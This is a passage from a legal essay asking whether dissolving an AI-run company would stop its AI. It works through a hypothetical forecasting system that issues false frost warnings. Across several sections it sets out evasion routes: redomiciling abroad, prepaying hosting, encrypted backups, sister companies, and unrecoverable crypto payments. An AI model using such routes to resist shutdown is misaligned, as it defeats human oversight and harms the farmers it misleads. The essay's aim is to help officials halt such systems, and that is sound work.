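An injunction leaves Larkfield in existence, but the state could try to dissolve the company instead. Alexander and Simon argue that "the off-switch issue is already solved" for an AI-run company, because a company has no fundamental right to go on existing and the state may dissolve it at its discretion. Most of their paper concerns AI systems that the law might one day recognise as natural persons. They suppose that such a system would have a right to go on existing, which a government would have to weigh against the human right to safety before switching it off. They cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who reaches the same conclusion about companies on moral grounds and observes that corporations "can be dissolved at will (with an appropriate process)".

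Spelled out, the argument that the company is no obstacle runs as follows:

1. An AI-controlled company has its legal powers only because a state registered it.
2. The state may dissolve any company it registered.
3. A dissolved company can no longer own property, make contracts or sue.
4. An AI system that loses these powers stops.
5. So the state can always stop an AI system that acts through a company.

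This is persuasive as a point about rights. Larkfield can demand a hearing before officials take its property, but no court has to treat the end of a company as the death of a person. But whether dissolution would stop the forecasting system depends on who can start the process, how long it takes and what happens to the servers.

### Who can ask for dissolution

Officials have limited discretion to dissolve a company. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that a corporation's charter was a contract, which New Hampshire could not rewrite without the corporation's consent. States responded by reserving the right to change their company statutes, so Delaware's legislature could abolish memberless LLCs altogether. But an official who wants to dissolve one particular company normally needs a ground that the statute recognises, and often a judge who agrees that it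 applies.

Company statutes mostly leave dissolution to people inside the company. In Delaware, a member or manager can ask the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's business disputes, to dissolve an LLC if it is no longer reasonably practicable to run the business in line with the operating agreement. Under the uniform act, illegal and oppressive conduct are also grounds for dissolution, but only members can petition. Larkfield has no members or managers, so nobody can petition under either law. If Larkfield and Marlow owned each other, Marlow could petition, but the forecasting system makes Marlow's decisions.

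Courts are also reluctant to grant these petitions. Bayern quotes a Delaware judge who said in 2009 that dissolution is a remedy the court "grants sparingly". A New York appeal court held in 2010 that a deadlocked LLC could be dissolved only if it could not operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. Cases like these are disputes between owners, and judges do not want to destroy a business that might be productive or choose between people who are equally to blame. Larkfield would easily avoid dissolution under the New York test, because its agreement commits it to follow the forecasting system and it does so every day.

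Delaware's attorney general has a better route, because state law lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for abuse or misuse of its powers. The court can then appoint a receiver to wind the company up. Publishing false frost warnings to move crop prices looks like a clear abuse. But the attorney general would have to prove it, and Larkfield's lawyer could contest the evidence, so a final decision might take many months, while an emergency order to the hosting firm can take effect in an afternoon. The farmers also cannot force the attorney general to act. If they live in Iowa, their own attorney general could try to stop Larkfield from doing business there, but could not dissolve a Delaware company.

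Farmers with unpaid judgments could instead force Larkfield into bankruptcy, and a trustee would take control of its property. A company with $400,000 in the bank can delay this for some time by paying its debts.

These routes, and the registry's own power to cancel a company, differ in whether Larkfield could reverse them:

| Route in Delaware | Who starts it | Ground | Can Larkfield reverse it? |
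|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolution by a court | A member or manager | The business cannot practicably follow its agreement | Only by persuading a court |
| Cancellation by a court | The attorney general | Abuse or misuse of the company's powers | Only by persuading a court |
| Bankruptcy | Creditors | The company is not paying its debts | Only by persuading a court |
| Cancellation by the registry | Nobody needs to ask | Three years' unpaid tax, or no registered agent | Yes, by filing a form and paying what it owes |

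### Cancellation for unpaid fees

Registries end far more companies than judges do, mostly because the owners stopped paying the fees. A Delaware LLC owes a flat annual tax of a few hundred dollars and loses its certificate if it leaves the tax unpaid for three years. It can lose the certificate sooner if its registered agent resigns and it does not appoint another within 30 days. No official investigates what the company has been doing in either case.

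Larkfield could prevent both by paying small bills on time and keeping an agent. If it failed to do so, it could apply for revival and pay the arrears. Delaware law would then treat the cancellation as never having happened, and any contracts Larkfield had made in the meantime would be valid. The uniform act is a little stricter. Its model text gives a company 60 days to correct the fault before the registry dissolves it, then two years to apply for reinstatement.

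Alexander and Simon call dissolution the corporate equivalent of a kill-switch in one passage and an off-switch in another. Cancellation for unpaid fees is closer to an off-switch, because it is reversible. But a reversible halt protects the public only if officials decide when it ends, and here the company can end it by paying. (Delaware's 2026 draft bill for AI-managed companies would give the state a power of suspension.)

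### Winding up a company with nobody in it

During the winding up, Larkfield keeps its legal powers as long as it uses them to close its affairs. This may include keeping the servers on, since customers may have paid for forecasts until the end of the season and a working system will probably sell for more than one in storage. Whoever conducts the winding up has to consider the creditors, including the farmers, whose compensation may depend on the sale price. Unless a judge forbids it, a conscientious liquidator might keep the forecasting system running for months and then sell it.

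In Delaware, the managers or members wind up the company unless the operating agreement says otherwise. Maria's agreement could let the forecasting system choose the liquidator. The Court of Chancery can appoint a liquidating trustee, but the statute allows only members, managers and people who have taken over a member's rights to ask for one. Creditors, and anyone else who shows good cause, can ask for a receiver once the company has filed its certificate of cancellation. Larkfield has no reason to file it, since a company that never finishes winding up keeps its bank account. The farmers would have to sue and request a receiver in that case, or wait for the attorney general to act.

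The uniform act gives the job of winding up a dissolved company with no members to the legal representative of its last member. This wording suits the executor of a member who has died, but it fits badly when the last member is alive and has left. Next in line are the people who still have a right to the company's profits. By default, Maria would keep that right when she withdrew, so she could appoint somebody to wind up Larkfield or ask a court to do it. A founder who wanted to leave nobody with any say would give up the profits too. The act would then appear to name no one who could begin the winding up, and a legally dissolved company might keep trading until somebody sued it.

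### A receiver without the passwords

Suppose a court appoints a receiver, but Maria has gone and only the forecasting system has the passwords. The receiver can still get into the company's accounts, because banks and hosting firms can change a customer's login. Once the receiver shows it the court order, the bank removes the old access and accepts the receiver's signature. The receiver can then check the bank statements to see whom Larkfield has been paying, and may find a second host, a cloud account or an office lease that the farmers' lawyer didn't know about. Finding the servers can be the slowest part of a shutdown, and a company that pays by bank transfer leaves a record of where the servers are.

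Each host can then suspend the machines at the receiver's request. If Larkfield rents virtual machines, the host can often save the contents of memory as well as the disks, which preserves the system's state so that the halt can be reversed. Cutting the power to a physical server loses whatever was in memory. If the system has encrypted its disks, the receiver can store or erase them but not read them, and so may be unable to sell the software or find out whether the system has sent a copy elsewhere.

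Cryptocurrency is different because no bank can reset the password. A receiver without the key cannot move the money, but a surviving copy of the AI that has the key can. The receiver should therefore have every known server suspended before telling the company anything.

### A cancelled certificate and a running server

Larkfield loses its legal powers once the winding up is over. The argument still fails, because removing a company from the register does not shut down its servers. If nobody has told the hosting firm about the dissolution and its bill is paid, the forecasting system can go on publishing frost warnings under the name of a company that no longer exists.

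Alexander and Simon accurately describe dissolution as an off-switch "for the corporation", but they draw a conclusion about the AI. Elsewhere in the paper, an off-switch suspends the software itself, and they sketch how this might work for AI systems with full rights. A trusted monitoring AI would quickly disable a system that showed signs of danger, and a board of humans and AIs would decide whether to restart it. An agent the system had appointed in advance would speak for it at the hearing. They propose nothing like this for AI-run companies because they regard that problem as solved. Under their scheme, officials might be able to halt an AI with fundamental rights faster than one with only an LLC.

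Another possible argument is that an AI system without rights of its own is just property, so officials with legal grounds can seize and stop it like any other machine. This is a much better argument than the one from dissolution, and it works just as well while the company still exists. Officials would still have to find the machine and reach somebody who can turn it off.

### Cutting off the money

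A defender of the "already solved" argument could also reply that computing power costs money, and a company that has lost its bank account and contracts cannot buy any. Dissolving the company would then stop the AI indirectly, by cutting off the computing power it runs on.

Cutting off the company's money stops the system if it pays for hosting month by month from an account that a receiver controls, and nobody else is willing to pay. This is most useful when the system's bank is known but its host is not. If the farmers' lawyer already knows who the host is, the judge can order the host to stop the process without waiting for the money to run out. Prepaid hosting can keep a system running for months after a freeze, as in the earlier Larkfield example. This approach fails if a sympathiser pays the bills or the system has enough cryptocurrency of its own, and it is slow if the company owns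 its building and servers. The software might also form a new company in another state.

Dissolution removes most of the advantages the company gave the AI. While Larkfield exists, it can sue a host that cuts it off, and that threat may make the host cautious. After cancellation, only a receiver could bring such a claim, and the receiver would probably want the servers off. The AI could still use whatever Larkfield had already paid for, along with means that don't require a company, such as an anonymous wallet or a human accomplice.

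This suggests that officials should halt the system first and dissolve the company afterwards. If they dissolve the company first, the system has months of notice to prepay its bills and copy itself. Dissolving the company after a halt makes a restart less likely, because nobody can use Larkfield's money to rent new servers.

### Ooki DAO

Two American cases, neither involving an AI system, show what happened when the authorities acted against software that had no ordinary owner. The earlier one began with bZeroX LLC, which ran a trading platform for bets on cryptocurrency prices. The platform consisted of smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs on a large network of independent computers. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and direct users' funds.

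In August 2021, bZeroX transferred control of its trading platform to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, whose members voted with digital tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading in the US, alleged that the founders expected this to put the platform beyond regulators' reach. The software ran as before, and dissolving bZeroX the following month would not have stopped it, because the platform no longer depended on the company.

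The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in September 2022. Since the DAO had no registered agent, the regulator served the papers through a help bot on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum. Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* reports that about 1,200 addresses held the DAO's token at the time and the DAO counted 103 members. The DAO never appeared in court, though four outside groups filed briefs disputing that it was an unincorporated association. Judge William Orrick found that it was one, and commodity trading law counts an association as a person. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently barred the DAO from offering the trades.

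The most important order for a halt, in the same court's *Judgment* (2023), required the DAO to take down the web pages that offered the trades. The same applied to every web host and domain registrar in the US that served the DAO and received notice of the order. They also had to preserve documents and tell the CFTC about any other sites they knew of. Orrick reasoned that removing the website might be the only way to give the injunction any effect.

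The platform was still operating when Orrick ruled, almost nine months after the lawsuit began, according to the CFTC's allegations, which he took as true because the DAO had not answered them. His order removed the public's main way of reaching the platform but left the smart contracts on Ethereum, where people who knew how could still use them directly unless the token holders paused trading.

The CFTC (2023) called the decision precedent-setting, but Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports that legal experts consider default judgments weak precedents. The case still shows that a court can proceed against an organisation that has no registration to cancel and doesn't respond to the lawsuit, and can direct orders to the businesses the organisation relies on.

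The same order would work better against Larkfield. Ooki DAO's web host ran only the website people used to reach the platform, while Larkfield's host runs the forecasting system itself, so the system would stop if the host complied. But Ooki DAO was easier to stop in one way, because human token holders controlled the keys and could have paused the software. Orrick's instructions to web hosts also covered only firms providing services in the US.

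### Tornado Cash

Nobody could pause the main part of Tornado Cash, software that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. Willett (2024) explains how it works in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A user sends 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), for example, to a pool and receives a password, which the user can later enter to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match withdrawals with deposits. The developers put the software on Ethereum in 2019 and could at first change it. In 2020, they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently prevented anyone from changing or removing at least twenty of the smart contracts, including the pools.

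In August 2022, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts, and a replacement three months later covered 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could no longer deal with any of them without a licence. Sanctions leave an organisation in existence but cut off its lawful business even more thoroughly than dissolution would, so the case is a good test of whether losing that business can stop software.

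Willett writes that the pools "continue operating" regardless of the sanctions and that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The pools had no hosting bill for the government to block, because users pay Ethereum a fee for each transaction. Dutch authorities arrested one developer and American prosecutors indicted two others, but none of the three could have switched the pools off. The developers still controlled some other parts of the software, and Willett notes that they could have disconnected those parts to comply.

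Six users sued the Treasury and lost in the trial court, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in November 2024. The sanctions law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that property must be something a person can own. Nobody can own the unalterable pools, because nobody can control them or exclude anyone from using them.

The US Department of the Treasury told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025. OFAC (2025) kept one of the founders, Roman Semenov, on the list. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the Treasury argued that the delisting gave the users everything they were entitled to and left the court nothing to decide. The users objected, and MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reports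 that the judge ruled in their favour at the end of April. Keely (2025), in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, adds that the judge permanently barred enforcement of the sanctions.

The ruling would not help Larkfield. It concerns the meaning of one word in a sanctions statute, and Larkfield's servers, licences and bank balance are things that somebody can own. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning probably does not apply even to a DAO that keeps some control over its software. An AI system that operates through a company is more exposed to legal action than Tornado Cash was, because the company owns things that officials can seize.

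The technical comparison is also weak. Ethereum's computers repeat one another's calculations, so running a large AI model there as a smart contract would be far too expensive. The model has to run on particular machines with particular owners. A founder could, however, put Larkfield's cryptocurrency on Ethereum, where the pools are, in an unalterable smart contract that paid a fixed sum every month to whatever address the forecasting system named. No receiver could recover that money, and the payments would continue after Delaware had cancelled Larkfield's certificate. But the system would still have to spend the money on a machine, and the machine's owner could turn it off.

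## Moving abroad, multiplying and hiding who is in control

Alexander and Simon rely on the power of governments to dissolve "the corporations they create", but a government cannot dissolve a corporation created by another. Delaware can cancel Larkfield because it created the company, but Iowa cannot, and Delaware cannot cancel a Cayman Islands company. LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that an AI system could exploit these limits by moving its company's legal home to another jurisdiction, and that most governments would not know a program was in charge.

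### Which law follows a company

Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal organisation wherever it does business. If Larkfield sells forecasts in Iowa, Iowa law can determine whether a false frost warning is fraud, but Delaware law determines whether Larkfield needs a member, who may manage it and whether its agreement can defer to a program. The usual justification is that a company would otherwise face conflicting demands. For instance, if Iowa and Delaware each applied different rules for choosing managers, Larkfield might have no manager whom both states recognised.

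Lawyers often say that the internal affairs doctrine concerns only shareholders, directors and officers, who have all chosen to take part in the company. LoPucki objects that the home jurisdiction also decides who may form a company, what they must disclose and how far humans must share in controlling it. Those rules affect people outside the company, such as farmers who never chose to deal with Delaware.

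Some places apply their own rules to companies from elsewhere. California applies parts of its corporation law to outside corporations that do most of their business there, but LoPucki points out that those parts cover matters like shareholder meetings, which are unimportant when software makes every decision. Several European countries have traditionally required a business to incorporate where it has its head office. The European Court of Justice weakened that requirement in *Centros* (1999). It held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company even though the company did no business in Britain and its owners wanted to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule. William Bratton and colleagues, whom LoPucki cites, found that soon after the court's rulings more than a tenth of newly incorporated companies in Germany were British.

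An Iowa judge could still order Larkfield to stop its false warnings. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize any property a foreign company keeps within its borders, which in practice makes the company subject to that government. But the Iowa judge could not dissolve Larkfield, because American courts have held that only the courts of a company's home state may do so.

### From Delaware to the Cayman Islands

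Suppose Delaware's attorney general begins to investigate Larkfield, and the forecasting system decides to move the company to the Cayman Islands. Cayman law requires an LLC to have at least one member at all times, so a memberless Larkfield would have to admit one before applying to move. If Marlow owns Larkfield, the company can apply immediately.

The forecasting system approves the move on Marlow's behalf. Larkfield then hires a licensed Cayman firm to provide a registered office, and applies to the Cayman registrar to register "by way of continuation". Larkfield also files a certificate in Delaware, pays any tax it owes and leaves the Delaware register. It is still the same company, with the same money, debts and contracts, and its servers have not moved. But Cayman law now governs its internal organisation, and Delaware no longer has a certificate to cancel. Delaware's courts can still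 hear claims for debts that Larkfield ran up before it left.

LoPucki lists three other ways to change a company's home. The company can merge into a new foreign company, or sell everything to one and then dissolve itself. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register locally while keeping its original registration, and later drop whichever becomes inconvenient. A sale is the hardest to detect because it may not appear in any public record. But a sale is awkward for Larkfield because Hollin and the hosting firm might have to agree to deal with a new customer. A conversion avoids this because the customer stays the same.

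Of the eight jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey, all except Japan and China let companies move both in and out by at least one of these routes. LoPucki concludes that rules against AI control of companies could not work until nearly all jurisdictions adopted them.

That conclusion is persuasive for a rule about who may control a company, but much less so for an attempt to stop one particular AI. Larkfield's conversion does not prevent the hosting firm from switching off the servers, and if officials can find and stop the program, the nationality of its company hardly matters. LoPucki acknowledges that governments might succeed in regulating algorithms directly, but assumes for the sake of argument that they will not, because an intelligent program could keep encrypted backups in several countries.

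Even to avoid dissolution, Larkfield would have to move abroad early. Once the attorney general has sued, a judge can forbid the move, and many registries refuse a company that is insolvent or facing a petition to wind it up.

### Registries with reasons not to ask

LoPucki's second concern is secrecy. Most American states register companies without finding out who owns them, so their officials can't tell an investigator who the owners are. According to LoPucki's table, the Cayman Islands is the only one of the eight foreign jurisdictions that doesn't collect owners' names. But the owner named on a register may be another company, such as Marlow.

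The usual proposal is to make companies disclose their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them. LoPucki expects that an AI-controlled company would then have to admit that an AI controls it or fraudulently name a human. He reports that the front men of criminal businesses usually confess when investigators confront them. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but the Treasury has since rolled it back. Nearly two dozen states have sued to stop the rollback, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*.

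According to LoPucki, registries ask few questions because they compete for registrations. Companies pay fees to the place that registers them and can register elsewhere, so a registry that asks difficult questions may lose customers. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano called this competition the "genius of American corporate law" in 1993, because it makes states respond quickly to what investors want. Investors can refuse to buy shares in a company whose home state protects them badly, but the farmers whom Larkfield misleads have no such choice. LoPucki predicts that when companies can choose their regulators, the competition will end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

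Some recent evidence supports this. The Network State Podcast's *The Crypto Islands* (2024) presents the Marshall Islands' 2023 law on decentralised autonomous organisations as a model for the world, and advertises that founders can set up such an organisation in 30 days. The guests include the law's architects and the founder of an organisation that handles the registrations. Argentina and Delaware have since drafted laws for AI-run companies. But a race to no regulation would not explain why the Argentine bill that Stanciuc describes still makes a human promoter liable without limit, or why Wyoming repealed its provision for algorithmically managed organisations.

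Havens also need access to foreign banks. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put the Cayman Islands on its list for closer monitoring in 2021 and the United Arab Emirates in 2022. Both tightened their rules to get off the list. LoPucki is right that a company can always look for a laxer registry, but a registration is much less useful if banks distrust the place that issued it.

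Bayern reads the internal affairs doctrine much as LoPucki does and concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent autonomous companies. They disagree about whether this is alarming. Bayern sees no fundamental difference between a business run by procedures involving many humans and one run by software that humans started.

LoPucki's own evidence gives Bayern's position some support, because it comes from human criminals and tax avoiders, who already move companies abroad and hide behind nominees. Investigators who follow a human fraudster's chain of companies to its end find somebody to arrest. At the end of Larkfield's chain they find a server, which is less useful to a prosecutor but very useful to anyone who wants to halt the system.

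### Thousands of companies in the Marshall Islands

A single company that moves abroad still has one name and one set of accounts. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) worry more about large numbers of companies. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They use the term machine corporation, or M-corp, for a company run by AI with no accountable human.

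In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) describes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators act against one, the whole group files court challenges at once, moves any assets within the regulators' reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold those assets. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker joins a computer network under many false identities. The M-corps' identities would be genuine, however, because each would be a registered company with the right to sue.

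The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had described a simpler version in *Human Indignity* (2018). A company creates a second, "suicidal" company, which carries out an illegal task for it and then ceases to exist. Threatening to dissolve the second company would be useless, because its dissolution is already planned.

Fines work badly against such companies too. Markovic reports Hoel and Aguirre's point that an M-corp can break the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, whereas a human manager must also consider prison. Suppose a false frost warning earns $50,000, regulators catch one in ten, and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000, so the warning loses money on average. But if the company issuing it never holds more than $5,000, a court can collect at most that amount, and the expected loss from the fine falls to $500.

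Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes a more general version of this argument in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide a business among many companies with very little money in each, which makes minimum capital rules ineffective. Owners keep most of the protection from liability even if they group a few units of the business into each company instead of giving every unit its own.

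### More companies or more copies

In this scenario, both the copies of the AI and the companies it controls can multiply. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, warns that if AIs could vote, they could clone themselves until they outvoted humans. Each copy would add one vote, but the number of companies doesn't depend on the number of copies, because one running copy can manage a thousand companies and a thousand copies can all work for one company.

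Extra companies also cost far less than extra running copies. If the forecasting system formed 99 sister companies in Delaware, they would owe about $30,000 a year in tax, at $300 each. Running 99 more copies of itself at $20,000 a month each would bring the hosting bill to $2 million a month, which would use up Larkfield's $400,000 in six days. Stored copies cost very little, however, so the system would do better to keep several backups and have one start whenever the running copy stopped.

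| What the system does | Order that stops working | Order that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Moves Larkfield to the Cayman Islands | Cancellation by Delaware | An order to the hosting firm or the bank |
| Forms 99 sister companies but runs one copy | A freeze on Larkfield's account | An order to the firm hosting that copy |
| Runs copies at several hosts and pays from one account | An order to one host | A freeze on the account, once any prepaid hosting ends |
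| Gives each copy its own company, host and account | Any order to a single company, bank or host | An order that reaches every host, if officials can find them all |

Only the arrangement in the last row is a serious problem for a regulator, and it is expensive unless most of the copies are idle. Even then, the copies may share a weakness. Zucca notes that when many entities run on the same model, one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. By the same logic, if Hollin supplies the model to all hundred companies from its own servers, it can cut them all off together.

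Extra companies don't protect the people behind the software either. Markovic cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

### What a thousand companies would run into

Filing a lawsuit does not suspend an existing court order, so if a court has ordered the servers switched off, they stay off while the M-corps' challenges wait for a judge. Filing a civil case in federal court costs about $400, so a thousand cases would cost about $400,000, which is all the money Larkfield has. Every company would also need a lawyer. Judges can combine cases that raise the same question and penalise lawyers who file baseless ones. A bankruptcy petition is more effective, because it automatically suspends most private claims against the company filing it. But it does not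 generally stop a regulator from enforcing public safety law, and it puts the company's affairs under a court's supervision.

American states require companies formed elsewhere to register and appoint a local agent before doing business in the state. In most states, an unregistered company cannot sue in the state's courts until it registers and pays what it owes. This would slow the mass litigation but do little to a business like Larkfield's. States may not use these rules to obstruct interstate commerce, and a company that only sells forecasts online to Iowa farmers, with no office or staff in Iowa, probably does not have to register there. According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre concede that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

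Banks are a better obstacle because, since 2018, American banks have had to identify a human with significant responsibility for running each company they take on as a customer. The forecasting system would have to find a nominee or invent a person, and do so again for every sister company. A bank might well notice if the same accountant were listed as running a hundred weather businesses, but with a hundred different accountants, any one of them could reveal the arrangement. Cryptocurrency avoids the check, but many hosting companies and landlords will not accept it.

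Fraudulent-transfer law covers money that M-corps pass to one another. Judges look for signs that a debtor meant to cheat its creditors, such as a transfer to a related company or one made soon after a lawsuit. A payment from Larkfield to a sister company the day after the farmers sued would show both, and a court could order the sister company to return the money. This can take months, though, and every further transfer adds another company for the farmers to pursue. They may also be unable to block transfers in advance. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge could not freeze a defendant's assets merely to ensure that it could pay damages later. The farmers would have to use state laws on seizing property before judgment, or show a claim to the particular money.

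The law is quicker to disregard new companies when the order concerns conduct. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court accepted that an order can bind a successor that the original defendant uses to try to evade it. If a judge forbids Larkfield to issue false warnings and the forecasting system resumes them the next morning through Larkfield Two, the farmers can ask the judge to enforce the existing order instead of filing a new lawsuit. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company that AIs would run and humans would own. It argues that the ease of forming new entities gives courts a reason to be less tolerant of owners who hide behind them. Less tolerance would help the farmers collect money from a human owner, but it would help less with an M-corp, which has only another company behind it.

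Forming replacement companies also takes time. Delaware can register an LLC within a day, but a Marshall Islands organisation takes 30 days, which is too slow for an emergency. A careful system would form spare companies and open their bank accounts in advance, but each company and account would leave a record that investigators could find before the system used it.

The companies all still need a machine to run the software. The largest models need clusters of specialised chips, which relatively few firms rent out. A court order like the one in the Ooki DAO case, addressed to every American host with notice of it, might therefore reach most of the places where such a model could run. A smaller model that fits on one server could run almost anywhere. This makes the M-corp scenario most realistic for modest systems, at least until the hardware for the most capable ones becomes more common.

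Moving the servers abroad is a much more serious obstacle than moving the company. An American judge can give orders to a cloud firm with a business in the United States even if its data centre is in Finland. If the host has no American business, the farmers need help from a court where it operates, and courts generally enforce foreign awards of money more readily than foreign orders to do something. Software could move abroad without a company if somebody paid for the server, but a company makes this easier because it can sign an ordinary hosting contract and pay by bank transfer.

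### Scenarios and observed cases

LoPucki, like Hoel and Aguirre, reasons from what the law permits. No AI system is publicly known to have moved a company abroad, or formed sister companies, to escape an order. The AI-run businesses that people can observe have owners who want publicity. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that the startup Skyfall AI is offering up to $1 million for a small software or online retail business so that its AI can run much of it, with less human involvement over time. Skyfall's founders would own the business and could presumably take back control. In the Andon Labs trial of November 2026, one model managed several businesses at once, although the organisers supplied the bank accounts.

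There is far more evidence about the legal half of the argument. Human businesses routinely change their home jurisdiction, nominees hold thousands of directorships, and Howard Parker kept his milk business going through a second company for years after a court ordered the first to pay. An AI system would need to do these things competently before anyone contacted its host, and little in the recent trials suggests that current systems could. However, those trials tested whether models could make a profit, which is much harder than filling in registration forms.

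## Reforms that require an accountable human in every company

When software does harm, the law looks for a legal person who used it, and then for a human behind that legal person. Blycha and colleagues present this as the current way to deal with the fact that nobody can put an AI system in jail. They write that even a corporation's responsibility stays tied to identifiable humans. This is true of Air Canada, but it is no longer true of Larkfield once Maria has left.

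Legislators and researchers have proposed five kinds of rule that might ensure every company has an accountable human, and some are already law. The rules block different routes to AI control.

| Rule | Zero-member LLC | Two LLCs that own each other | Paid nominee | Inattentive owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory dissolution after 90 days without a member | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| A human with real control in every company | Closed | Closed | Open unless officials test for control | Open unless officials test for control |
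| Ban on AI personhood | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Verified disclosure of beneficial owners | Open but visible | Open but visible | Open and hard to see | Open, with the owner's name on record |
| No defence that the AI acted alone | Open | Open | Open | Open |

### A limit that no agreement can change

Larkfield can outlast the uniform act's 90-day limit only if its operating agreement may override that limit. A legislature could rule out an override by adding the limit to the list of rules that no agreement may change. *Algorithmic Entities* quotes Bayern's remark that legislatures "can easily amend the LLC acts to prevent it", but criticizes Bayern for never suggesting what the amendment would contain.

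The amendment would not be very hard to draft. It would need an exception for shelf companies that have never traded, and a judge should be able to give more time to a family still disputing a dead member's estate. Enforcement would be harder, because Larkfield has no reason to report that its 90 days are up and its host will not turn away a paying customer. An annual filing that named a current member would give the registry something to check. The amendment should also provide for a court-appointed receiver, because the uniform act may leave nobody to wind up a company whose founder has given up her share of the profits.

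Even a well-drafted amendment would prevent only zero-member LLCs, and only in the states that passed it. Maria would pay a second filing fee to form Marlow and continue as before.

### A human with real control

Hoel and Aguirre want a much broader rule. As Markovic reports it, a jurisdiction would require every company that it charters or that does business there to have an identifiable human who really controls the company and is accountable for its conduct. Larkfield and Marlow would both fail, since neither has such a human. If Iowa adopted the rule, Larkfield would need one to sell forecasts there even if it moved to the Cayman Islands, where the law doesn't require one. Wyoming's existing test of human control applies only to companies that register there as DAOs.

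How well these reforms work depends largely on what counts as real control. A human has real control over a shutdown only if she may lawfully order the system to stop, knows how to carry out the order, and cannot lose her position before she does. Maria might fail this test if she had stopped reading the reports, and Tom, the retired accountant who signs whatever the software sends him, almost certainly would.

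Hoel and Aguirre also propose a national registry of AI agents, with identifiers like licence plates that tie each agent to a human supervisor. If every forecast carried its agent's number, the farmers could look up the supervisor without first working out which company was behind the forecast. But an agent can run without a number, so the registry would work only if banks, hosting firms and customers refused to deal with unnumbered agents. Somebody would also have to decide whether copies of one system share a number or each need their own.

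A related proposal would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read. Markovic explains that evidence of an AI-run company's intent might lie in millions or billions of logged documents, and that some developers are training models to reason in formats humans find harder to follow. The farmers don't need to prove intent to get an injunction, so the ban would matter more to a prosecutor than to them. It could still help stop the system sooner if its readable notes recorded where it had stored its backups.

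The last part of the plan relies on banks. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that FATF, the intergovernmental body whose pressure led the Cayman Islands to tighten its rules, could update its anti-money-laundering standards to deny banking to companies without an accountable human. That threat would probably work on the Marshall Islands. But Maria formed Larkfield in Delaware, and FATF has less hold over the United States, which LoPucki calls the world's largest supplier of anonymous companies. In 2016 FATF rated American measures against the misuse of companies inadequate, and Congress took more than four years to pass a disclosure law.

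### State laws against AI personhood

State legislators have taken a different approach by declaring that an AI cannot be a legal person. Their concerns went beyond companies. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how Idaho representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) provides that artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and the environment, "shall not be granted personhood". It preserves the status of any corporation or other business entity that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022. This exception covers an LLC formed in 2026 if the date refers to kinds of entity, because Idaho recognised LLCs long before 2022. If the date refers to individual companies, the exception does not cover a new LLC, but the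 ban probably would not apply to it anyway, because the ban does not mention companies and a judge would have to classify an LLC as an inanimate object.

Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is more tightly drafted. It bars courts, legislative bodies and rule-making agencies from granting legal personhood to an AI or recognising it in one. Its definition of legal personhood covers the rights and duties of non-human persons as well as individuals, so a Utah judge could not treat the forecasting system as a kind of corporation either. But the party in court would be Larkfield, and companies are not on the statute's list of things denied personhood, which also includes land, plants, weather and astronomical objects.

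The farmers' lawyer could still base an argument on the word "recognize". The lawyer might say that a judge in effect recognises the AI's personhood by enforcing an operating agreement that makes every output of the system a company decision. Nichols's explanation of the Idaho law supports this argument a little. In an email that *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reprints, she objects to giving machines "the same standing as humans or corporations in courts and contracts". The legal writer Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, also sees a conflict between Idaho's ban and companies that operate through AI, and concludes that Idaho should repeal the ban.

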